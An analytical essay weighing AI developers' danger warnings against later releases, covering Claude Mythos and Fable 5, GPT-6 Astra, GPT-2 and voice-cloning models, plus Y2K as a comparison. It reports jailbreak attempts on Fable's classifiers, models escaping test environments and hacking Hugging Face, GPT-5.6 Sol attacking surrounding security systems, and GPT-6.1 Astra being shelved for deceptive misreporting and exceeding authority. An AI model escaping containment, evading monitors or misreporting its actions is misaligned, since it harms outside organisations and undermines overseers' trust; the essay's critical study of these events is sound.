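Testing a model on a heavily audited project can show whether it finds flaws that everyone else has missed, but gives a poor estimate of what it would find in ordinary code, where nobody has removed the easy ones. A low count could also mean either that the model is weak or that the code is strong. To compare models fairly, someone would have to give each of them the same old version of curl and the same budget, then count how many of the flaws confirmed since that version was released each model found. Mythos had 271 successes on Firefox, a much larger program that is also well tested, so a prediction about the next project based on either curl or Firefox alone will probably be wrong.

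The November scan was a separate exercise by OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important open-source projects. curl had joined the service, and on 5 November it received an email disclosing "45 security vulnerabilities". Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described.

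The success rate of the 45 reports depends on whether every real problem counts or only vulnerabilities. Forty-one reports (91%) described a real problem, which is close to the true-positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard. Only five (11%) described an actual vulnerability, so the claim of "45 vulnerabilities" was wrong. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". About 80% of them were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in the year.

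Some of that difference arose because curl had raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability and now classed more borderline cases as ordinary bugs. Stenberg also did not think Anthropic says which model the scanner uses. The change from one in five to five in 45 is therefore not evidence that Mythos improved or declined. It does show that the labels on such reports were still unreliable six months later, even when the reports were useful. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

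### The five claims after the tests

The tests support the measured result better than they support Anthropic's other four claims. People outside Anthropic designed ExploitBench, which used a different browser and showed the same large gap in exploit-building that Anthropic had reported on Firefox.

The evidence partly supports the claim about real conditions. Mythos found many real flaws in a current browser and could take over a weakly defended network from inside. But no outsider tested it against a company that was defending itself, or confirmed working exploits for *every* major operating system and browser.

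Mythos's advantage over other tools depends on the task. It had a clear lead in building exploits, where the sceptics were mostly wrong. They were mostly right about finding flaws, where its lead was smaller or at least uncertain. For some web testing, GPT-5.5 was the better choice.

No test of this kind can confirm the forecast of severe harm. GPT-5.5's three successes in AISI's simulation do support Anthropic's narrower prediction that other developers would soon have similar abilities.

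The model's lead in building exploits makes Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it plausible, but doesn't prove it was the only reason. The Decoder relays a *Financial Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was waiting until it had enough computing power to serve customers. Both reasons could be true. Fort's results weaken the argument for limiting flaw-finding to a small group, since cheap models can already do some of it, but they do little to justify releasing a model that can also write the exploits.

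## Interpreting a later general release

Nine weeks after Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, it released a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Some critics thought this showed that the alarm had been unjustified. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that "the world has not ended" and that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door" just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. Some of the people who wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had since moved to Anthropic, and Marcus accused them of repeating a pattern of "scare, hype, release" for seven years.

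The argument is that a developer calls its model too dangerous to release, then releases it soon afterwards even though it is just as dangerous, so the alarm was false or it was marketing.

A later general release does not prove that the alarm was hype. The developer might have been right about the danger and released the model anyway, because it needed the money or feared losing customers to a rival. In that case the alarm was accurate and the release was reckless, which is a more serious charge than hype.

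The danger of a release depends on what the model can do, who may use it, which requests it will carry out, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. The last three can change within weeks while the model's ability stays the same, so each case needs checking.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April, Anthropic wrote that its "eventual goal" was to let customers use "Mythos-class models at scale". It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these on a less risky Opus model. Anthropic therefore planned from the first day to release something like Mythos later. "Too dangerous to release" is a fair summary only if "without better safeguards" is added, which Marcus did not do.

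The timing is more awkward for Anthropic. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it said it had them. It has since explained that it doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. That may be how it solved the problem so quickly, but a company rushing to meet a launch date would also have added staff. The safeguards themselves are therefore better evidence than the dates.

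On 9 June, Anthropic launched one model under two names, one of which, Claude Fable 5, anyone could buy. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and attempts to evade the rules. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. The same happens when someone seems to be collecting Fable's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

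Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity block. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and promised biologists a separate programme that would lift the biology block but keep the cybersecurity one. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

In June, Anthropic withheld from the public the ability it had warned about in April. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was more accurate than Marcus's claim that "anyone can now use" Mythos. But the model still had the ability behind a filter, and people can sometimes get past filters.

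Most of the early evidence on the filter came from Anthropic. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tests. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and did not find one. An unnamed partner sent single harmful requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable did not comply with any of them.

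To its credit, Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. This is the most worrying result, because a criminal group would have much longer to try.

### The suspension

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026), and a script Willison was running lost access to Fable at 9:59 p.m. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

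Anthropic gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government imposed export controls after learning of the researchers' report.

Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Fort made much the same argument against Mythos in April, when he showed that cheap models could recognise its showcase flaws, and Anthropic's argument has a similar weakness. The comparison suggests that the Amazon researchers had not extracted anything special from Fable, but it doesn't rule out that their method could extract more.

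Anthropic addresses that worry with a "safety margin", setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that someone who gets slightly past the filter still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got no further than this margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work.

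The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives the time from the order to its withdrawal as 18 days. Other outlets rounded this to two or three weeks.

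According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, either officials overreacted on 12 June or the agreed wording is more positive than their first assessment. The order at least shows that the government did not regard the release as proof that the danger had been imaginary.

The dispute also reversed Anthropic's incentives. In April it had reason to stress how much such a model could do, but in June its product was offline and it had reason to stress how little the bypass had revealed. Its comparison with other models is more useful than either statement, and would be even more useful if outsiders had the prompts to repeat it.

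### What else had changed by June

Safeguards are only one possible reason for releasing a model that a developer had held back. Each reason would leave different evidence.

| Possible change | Evidence that it was at work |
|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Outsiders attack the released version and cannot get the dangerous outputs; the developer keeps the blocks even when customers complain |
| A head start for defenders | Maintainers have fixed most of the known severe flaws, and users have installed the fixes |
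| Rivals at the same level | A model that anyone can buy already does as well on the same tests |
| A different model under a related name | The developer's documents identify a different model, and its test results differ |
| More computing supply | New capacity, lower prices, an end to usage limits |
| Commercial need | A share sale or falling revenue close to the launch; internal messages that put the launch date ahead of the tests |

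For Fable, the best evidence concerns the safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November, five months after the launch, Fable 5.2 still blocked exploit-writing, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research. If Anthropic had invented the danger for publicity, it could have dropped these blocks once the April headlines faded. The blocks annoy paying customers, and they don't let Anthropic charge more for the unblocked version, since its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives one price for both.

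However, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. It says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop could mean that the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests, or that they now let more harmful ones through. The only way to find out which is for outsiders to attack the new version afresh.

The defenders' head start was too small to justify the release. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 such flaws but not yet reported them. It did not claim in June that defenders had caught up.

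Rivals had come closer to Mythos. GPT-5.5 had completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, but it was still well behind Mythos at building exploits, the ability that Fable's classifiers were meant to block. In any case, as with the copies of GPT-2, a rival's progress makes withholding a model less effective but doesn't make the model safer.

Fable 5 was a different model from Mythos Preview. That difference matters for judging whether Anthropic kept its word, but hardly matters for safety. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

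The supply of computing power probably affected the release date. The leaked draft had described Mythos as expensive to run, and the price per token had fallen by 60% by June. But capacity was still short. Anthropic included Fable in its subscriptions only until 22 June, and planned to charge separately for it after that until the company had enough computing power.

There were commercial reasons too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic head of product management, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged some hurry in its own post, saying that the priority was to release Fable safely as soon as possible, even if the safeguards were too broad.

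These pressures may explain why Anthropic released Fable in June instead of September, but they are weak evidence about whether its April warning was true. If the warning was an advertisement, it advertised a feature that Anthropic then blocked in the version it sold to the public. The publicity could still have helped sell the model's other features, so Marcus may be right that Anthropic benefited from the alarm, but he has not shown that the alarm was false.

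Access to the unblocked versions has also widened. In October Anthropic expanded its verification programme so that security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, and by November customers on its business plan could use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning tool without joining the programme. Anyone who judges the danger only by the general release will miss these changes, which bring more people closer to the abilities that caused the alarm.

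### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took less than half as long. On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new attacks on such systems when given only a general goal.

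OpenAI published no scores that day. It cited preliminary tests and expert opinions, and said it had reached its conclusion the night before. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. The announcement was a precautionary classification, so a reader in August had good evidence that OpenAI was worried but very little evidence of what Astra could do.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer running the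 browser.

OpenAI began the rollout two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get the model first and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

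This sequence doesn't fit Marcus's formula well. By OpenAI's account, the evidence of danger grew stronger before the release. The company said that its safeguards now reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, not that the alarm had passed. Critics who think it was wrong to release Astra can therefore fully accept the warning.

In those weeks, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that can stop the model if it acts without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also isolated its testing environments more thoroughly after the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI had taken a week to discover. In simulated tests with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

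The evidence on misuse was less reassuring. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own training. OpenAI has classifiers and other checks to catch those attempts, so the most important figure is how often an attack gets past all the layers. OpenAI did not give that figure on 1 September, when it promised more details in the system card.

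By November the strongest functions were still restricted. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, only to selected, vetted customers. OpenAI said the model had helped to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. As with Anthropic's early totals, those numbers need checking by Linux's maintainers, but they are some evidence that OpenAI was restricting a real capability.

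### Models that stayed back

OpenAI had planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had dropped the launch over safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed this on 28 September and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian article based on a Reuters report.

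This time the problem was the model's own conduct. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems department, said the model had not met the company's standard for doing only what users had authorised or for telling them what it had done. The *Journal* reported that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. OpenAI published no test results with the decision, so outsiders could not judge how serious the failures were.

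The model appears to have stayed unreleased. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page compared Fable 5.2 with its main competitors, and the general-purpose OpenAI model listed was still GPT-6 Astra. Shelving a model can be good publicity for a company that wants to look careful, and the company gives up less if it already has a recent flagship on sale. But a formula that ends in "release" does not predict that a company will shelve a model.

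Three voice models are lesser-known exceptions. In June 2023 Meta introduced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio, and withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which needed a 15-second sample, and limited voice cloning to a small group of partners. A few months later Microsoft published a paper on VALL-E 2, warned that people could use it to impersonate others, and said it had no plans to offer the model to the public.

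A year after the preview, OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine's cloning function widely. It was already using Voice Engine to produce the preset voices in its products, so here too the company sold the harmless function while holding back the risky one. It is unconfirmed whether any of the three had reached the public under another name by December 2026.

These cases show that a developer can cite a danger and withhold a model without releasing it a few months later. They do not prove that the companies were sincere. Other firms were already selling voice cloning, and a large company may have seen little profit in joining them and a serious risk of lawsuits.

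### The cases together

| Model | Date of alarm | Stated reason | Evidence then public | Later release | Interval | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Abusive or deceptive text at scale | Samples and language scores | Full model, in stages, by November 2019 | About 9 months | Others had built similar models; OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | Misuse of imitated voices | Paper and audio samples | None confirmed | – | – |
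| Voice Engine | March 2024 | Impersonation | Audio samples and partners' uses | Cloning for selected partners; no general release confirmed | – | – |
| VALL-E 2 | Mid-2024 | Impersonation | Paper and audio samples | None confirmed | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; safeguards not ready | A few detailed cases and Anthropic's own tests | Fable 5, a related model with risky requests blocked, 9 June 2026 | 63 days | New classifiers, a lower price, a planned share listing |
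| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability | No scores | Rollout from 3 September 2026, advanced cyber functions limited | 27 days | More refusals and monitoring; a firmer finding of danger |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions | Company statements, no test results | None known | – | – |

GPT-2 is the only one of the seven whose developer is known to have later released to everyone what it had withheld. This makes it the best example for Marcus's argument, although the release came after nine months and several published studies. The public received most of what Fable and Astra could do, but the functions that caused the alarm remained restricted.

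### Loud alarms, quiet releases and selective memory

None of the three releases was secret, though people who make the "scare, hype, release" argument sometimes add that the release is quiet, so the public remembers only the scare. Fortune, Axios and Bloomberg all covered Fable on launch day and mentioned the earlier warning. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) led with the contrast between the warning and the release. OpenAI held a press briefing for Astra, where its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI).

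The releases may still have reached fewer people than the alarms. Settling that would take more than a few examples. Someone would have to count articles in the same outlets over the same number of days after each event, and separate stories about the danger from ordinary product reviews. The suspension would complicate the count for Fable, because it brought the danger back into the news three days after the launch.

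Gradual changes are much easier to miss. Anthropic announced October's wider access to its cybersecurity models in a note at the top of its April page about Project Glasswing, and the fall in Fable's blocks was one detail in a product launch. Someone who reads only headlines could easily believe the restrictions haven't changed since June.

Memory also makes the pattern look more regular than it is. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. When a model comes out after an alarm, journalists can write a second story contrasting what the company said before with what it did later, but they have nothing new to report if the model stays unreleased.

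Suppose developers withhold ten models because of some danger and release four of them within months. Each of the four makes the news twice, while the other six get no coverage after the first announcement. A reader who remembers only the four will conclude that withheld models always come out within months, when only 40% did.

Marcus's article relies on two cases, GPT-2 and Mythos, and he stresses that some of the same people were behind both. If he is right, the cases are evidence of those people's habits and weaker evidence of what Meta or Microsoft would do.

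The seven cases in the table cannot give the true share either. Some were included because they are famous, and others because they break the pattern. GPT-6.1 Astra has also had far less time to come out than GPT-2 took. A fair estimate would need a list of every model that a developer withheld on stated safety grounds, whether or not it was later released, with the same follow-up period for each. The list would also have to record whether the developer released the dangerous function or only the rest of the model, because counting Fable as a full release would build Marcus's conclusion into the data.

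## Finding out whether the harm came

A developer's decision to release a model does not show whether the harm it warned about has happened. Writing the prediction down before looking at what happened is a safer way to judge. People often think of recent events and then ask whether the warning fits them, which lets them make almost any warning look right or wrong.

A useful note states the harm (who does what to whom), the date by which it should happen, and the measure that will show whether it did. The date matters because a forecast without one can never be proved wrong. Most alarms leave out at least one of the three. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the fallout "could be severe" had no date or measure. Axios reported a private warning that large-scale cyberattacks were "much more likely in 2026", which had a date but no measure. In such cases, readers have to supply the missing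 part themselves and note that they did.

The choice of measure can change the answer several-fold. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 495 software flaws that attackers had newly begun to exploit. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 239 for the same six months, and 82 on the list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Anyone who picks a list after seeing the totals can make the period look calm or alarming. Flashpoint also calls its total "a 191% increase" over CISA's. A hurried reader could easily mistake this comparison of two lists for the same period for growth in attacks.

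Once the date has passed, the outcome belongs in one of six categories.

| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | The harm happened by the date, on roughly the predicted scale | The chosen measure, and a link between the harm and the ability |
| Averted | The harm would have happened, but somebody prevented it | An attack or fault that someone stopped, or worse results where nobody acted |
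| Late | The harm happened after the date | The same measure, checked again later |
| Arrived in another form | The ability named in the warning caused a different harm | A link to that ability |
| False alarm | The harm would not have happened even if nobody had acted | No harm to people who took no precautions and gained nothing from anyone else's |
| Cannot be known | The evidence fits several of the outcomes above | An account of which records are missing |

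An alarm that contains several claims may need several entries.

### Why "nothing happened" settles so little

If a predicted disaster does not happen, there may never have been a danger, or the precautions may have worked. The standard example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could process 2000 as 1900. Predictions ranged from wrong bills to the collapse of power grids. Governments and companies spent an estimated $500 billion on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 almost nothing serious went wrong.

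The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), judged that the American share of the spending, about $100 billion, had been necessary. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money was wasted. Neither was neutral, since the committee had spent nearly two years raising awareness of the problem and Quiggin had published sceptical articles in 1999.

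Quiggin's main evidence was a comparison between countries. If repairs had prevented a disaster, places that made few repairs should have suffered one. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and most of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. Many small businesses and schools in richer countries also did little. None of them had significant trouble. Quiggin added that many organisations had already had to handle 2000 dates in 1999, when their 2000 financial year began. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, but no critical system failures were reported that year.

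The comparison works only if the places that spent little were also unprotected, and *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) gives reasons to doubt that. Multinational companies had already been working with Italian utilities, apparently without telling the government. When Italy's coordinator began checking with the utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Countries that started late could check only the equipment that earlier ones had reported as vulnerable. In Russia and Ukraine, engineers ran some power plants by hand and had American and European help with essential repairs. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The Conversation, adds that software patches protected people who had done nothing themselves.

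Quiggin answered that if the danger had required people to check vast numbers of individual devices, latecomers could not have caught up so easily. If copying was enough, Australia could have waited and copied too. Somebody had to go first, but he is right that this does not justify every rich country spending as if it were the first.

The records are also poor. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international coordinating centre, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman said that many people abroad were embarrassed and kept quiet. But the committee also published some of the best evidence for the sceptics. In late 1998, experts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other machines,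 to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

Y2K therefore needs more than one entry. The faults in accounting and payroll software were real, and people fixed them either beforehand or when they appeared. The predicted collapse from embedded chips looks mostly like a false alarm. We can't know whether the full $500 billion was needed, partly because nobody seriously evaluated the spending while the evidence was fresh. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that, twenty-five years later, hardly anyone had changed their mind.

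Incentives added to the uncertainty. A manager who advised waiting would have been blamed for any failure, while one who advised repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Umpleby describes the manager of a large British project who expected only small effects but did not tell his worried superiors, because he needed their commitment to get changes made. Insiders can therefore sound more alarmed in public than they really are.

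Researchers still have time to plan a better comparison for AI. For software flaws, they could decide now to compare the number of break-ins at organisations that install a fix promptly with the number at similar organisations that do not. If attackers leave both groups alone, the danger was probably small.

### What became of the GPT-2 warning

In February 2019, OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be used to generate deceptive and abusive text at scale, but it didn't say when this might happen. The release of the full model that November is a natural point for a first check, and by then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

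That finding is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. Governments do not discuss their plans on public forums, and most people could not get the full model until November, so the lack of misuse is little evidence of what they would have done with it. OpenAI also predicted in its November post that misuse would become more likely as such programs became more reliable and coherent. Later models can be used to test that prediction.

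The first evidence was about whether models could write persuasive propaganda. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* describes an experiment in which American readers saw either real articles by foreign propagandists or articles from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and in some conditions they were as persuasive as the originals when a fluent English speaker improved the instructions or selected the best output. As in the GPT-2 surveys, the best scores came when a person worked with the model.

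*Generative propaganda* covers a real campaign by a propaganda site with ties to Russia. After the site adopted AI tools, it produced more disinformation on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This is close to OpenAI's earlier description of a propagandist producing more without losing quality.

Propaganda made with AI may not reach many people. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* reports that analysts at the security firm Recorded Future found little engagement with a Russian campaign's website. The site appeared to be machine-written, though the analysts could not prove it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that propagandists were using AI to help write articles and build tools, but that none of these attempts had produced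 a breakthrough. But Google can see what people do with its own models much better than what they do with other companies' models.

According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people in 2016 who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak. The items reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still disagree about what effect they had. A language model could replace many of the writers, but it would not provide the audience or resolve the disagreement about the items' effect.

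The first half of OpenAI's warning, about production, came true late and through other models. No one can yet know whether the text has done much political damage. The later campaigns did not depend on GPT-2, so they do not show that OpenAI needed to withhold it.

### The forecast of AI-driven attacks

Figures for the first half of 2026 also come too early to test Anthropic's forecast for that year. They cover only twelve weeks after the April announcement, and Anthropic did not expect models at the level of Mythos to be widely available before late November. The figures can still disprove predictions of an immediate wave of attacks.

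The most detailed figures are in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which VulnCheck published in July. Garrity compared flaws in the public catalogue with those that attackers are known to have used.

| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws as a share of newly published ones | 1.9% (first half of 2025) | 1.4% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 (2025) | about 200 |
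| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 28.93% (2025) | 23.43% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

The number of flaws newly seen to be exploited was 10% higher than in the previous six months, but the share in the first row fell because the number of published flaws grew by 45%. The last row is the most worrying, because defenders had less time to install fixes. AI may have contributed to that, but Garrity's figures do not show the cause. A third of the exploited flaws were in website-management software, many of them in WordPress plugins, which have long been a favourite target.

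Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Anthropic's Project Glasswing accounted for 126 published flaws, and attackers had used one of them. Garrity concluded that AI's abilities in this field had been hyped beyond the evidence, and that the impact so far was "real but modest".

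That is a fair reading of the data, but the data leave out the case people fear most, in which a criminal finds a flaw with AI and keeps it secret. The 1,061 flaws are ones that somebody reported and took credit for. If investigators later discover a criminal's attack, they may never learn that AI was involved. The 1.3% is therefore good evidence on whether publishing AI discoveries helps attackers, but it doesn't reliably show how often attackers use AI. A list of exploited flaws also counts each flaw once, whether criminals used it against one company or ten thousand. Testing a forecast of large-scale attacks would require counts of victims or losses.

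Other firms' reports are more alarming. Rapid7 (2026) announced that "newly exploited vulnerabilities jumped from 8% to 40%" in the second quarter. The headline omits what these percentages are a share of, and readers would need to know that before comparing them with Garrity's figures. Both companies sell products that help customers decide which flaws to fix.

The clearest case of attackers using AI to find a flaw came in May. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. An intruder with a valid password could use the flaw to skip the second step of a login. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. Its published reasons are based on the style of the attackers' code, such as textbook formatting and an invented severity score. This is good evidence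 that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

Google told the software's maker, which fixed the flaw. Google said that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. Real attackers had a plan, which is evidence that Y2K mostly lacked. Still, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the attackers' own mistakes had probably interfered with the exploit, so it might have failed without Google. The evidence shows only that the attack was probably averted, either by Google or by those mistakes. According to SecurityBrief UK, Google did not believe that the criminals had used Mythos. The case therefore supports the general warning about AI and hacking, but keeping Mythos restricted could not have prevented the attack.

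### Flaws found and attacks carried out

By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg. This is a count of flaws that people found and reported, whether or not anyone exploited them, though a headline could easily present it as damage. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into.

The reports did take up a lot of the maintainers' time. Stenberg filed the 45 from Anthropic's November scan one by one over several days to soften the effect on his team, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. Another 23 reports of ordinary bugs came with them, which nobody had looked at yet. He also complained about how long AI-written reports are. The scan gives curl's users better software, but the visible effect of AI flaw-finding at curl in 2026 was extra work for the maintainers.

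Fixing a flaw averts an attack only if an attacker would have found the flaw and used it before the fix. In the Glasswing records, Garrity found 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. So flaws can come to light without Anthropic's help, which is slight evidence that attackers could have found some too. Some of the fixes have probably prevented attacks, but nobody can say how many.

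The second half of 2026 will be a fairer test because the public could use Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra by then, though with their most dangerous functions blocked. A full count for those months on VulnCheck's measure cannot exist before January 2027, and it will still be provisional because evidence that attackers used a flaw often appears months or years after the flaw is published.

### Harm that came in another form

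In April Anthropic also said that an early version of Mythos had left its test environment. Many readers dismissed this as a story meant to make the product sound formidable. From July, developers disclosed that AI agents had entered the systems of real organisations during testing. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked in July after escaping their test environment.

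These disclosures show that the kind of event Anthropic described in April can happen and can harm people outside the laboratory, so readers were wrong to dismiss the account because it sounded like fiction. Critics are still right that Anthropic gave outsiders no way to check it. An intrusion by another company's models cannot confirm the details of what Mythos did or show why Anthropic told the story.

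The April warning was right that such models could break into computers. The main forecast, however, was that criminals and hostile states would use them, and the intrusions do not fulfil it because the developers' own tests caused the damage. The warning's main remedy, restricting who can buy a model, would not have prevented this, and at least one of the models that entered Hugging Face had not been released.

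"Arrived in another form" is the easiest category to abuse, because something bad always happens eventually. It helps to have a strict rule that a harm counts only if the ability named in the warning caused it. The break-in at Hugging Face meets this rule, but the fall in cybersecurity shares after the Mythos leak does not, because investors were reacting to the news and no attack had involved the model.

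### Harms that no announcement had warned of

Checking what followed each warning will reveal the false alarms, but not the harms that no announcement warned of. To find those, a researcher has to start from a year's known harms and search backwards for a warning of each. A critic who checks only the warnings will conclude that developers exaggerate, even if developers have overlooked more dangers than they invented.

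AI products themselves are one candidate. The warnings about Mythos and Astra concerned AI as a tool for attacking other software. In the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including programs for building models and running agents. Attackers who got in through one of these flaws collected passwords and installed software that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. Such products often hold a company's private data and the keys to its other systems. Security specialists may well have expected attacks on AI products, but the year's best-known alarms were about something else.

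Another possible harm is junk exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025 and attributed much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which did not work or was misleading. Defenders who have to test such code lose time even if no attacker could use it.

Misuse of ordinary models is also easy to overlook when the alarm is about the most capable new one. Google Threat Intelligence Group described Android malware that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, to decide what to press on the victim's screen.

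Counting misses also requires deciding what qualifies as a warning. A 244-page system card can mention almost every danger somewhere, so if any mention counted, its developer would almost never miss one. It is fairer to count a warning only if the people at risk could have noticed it and acted on it.

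## Turning the record into a probability

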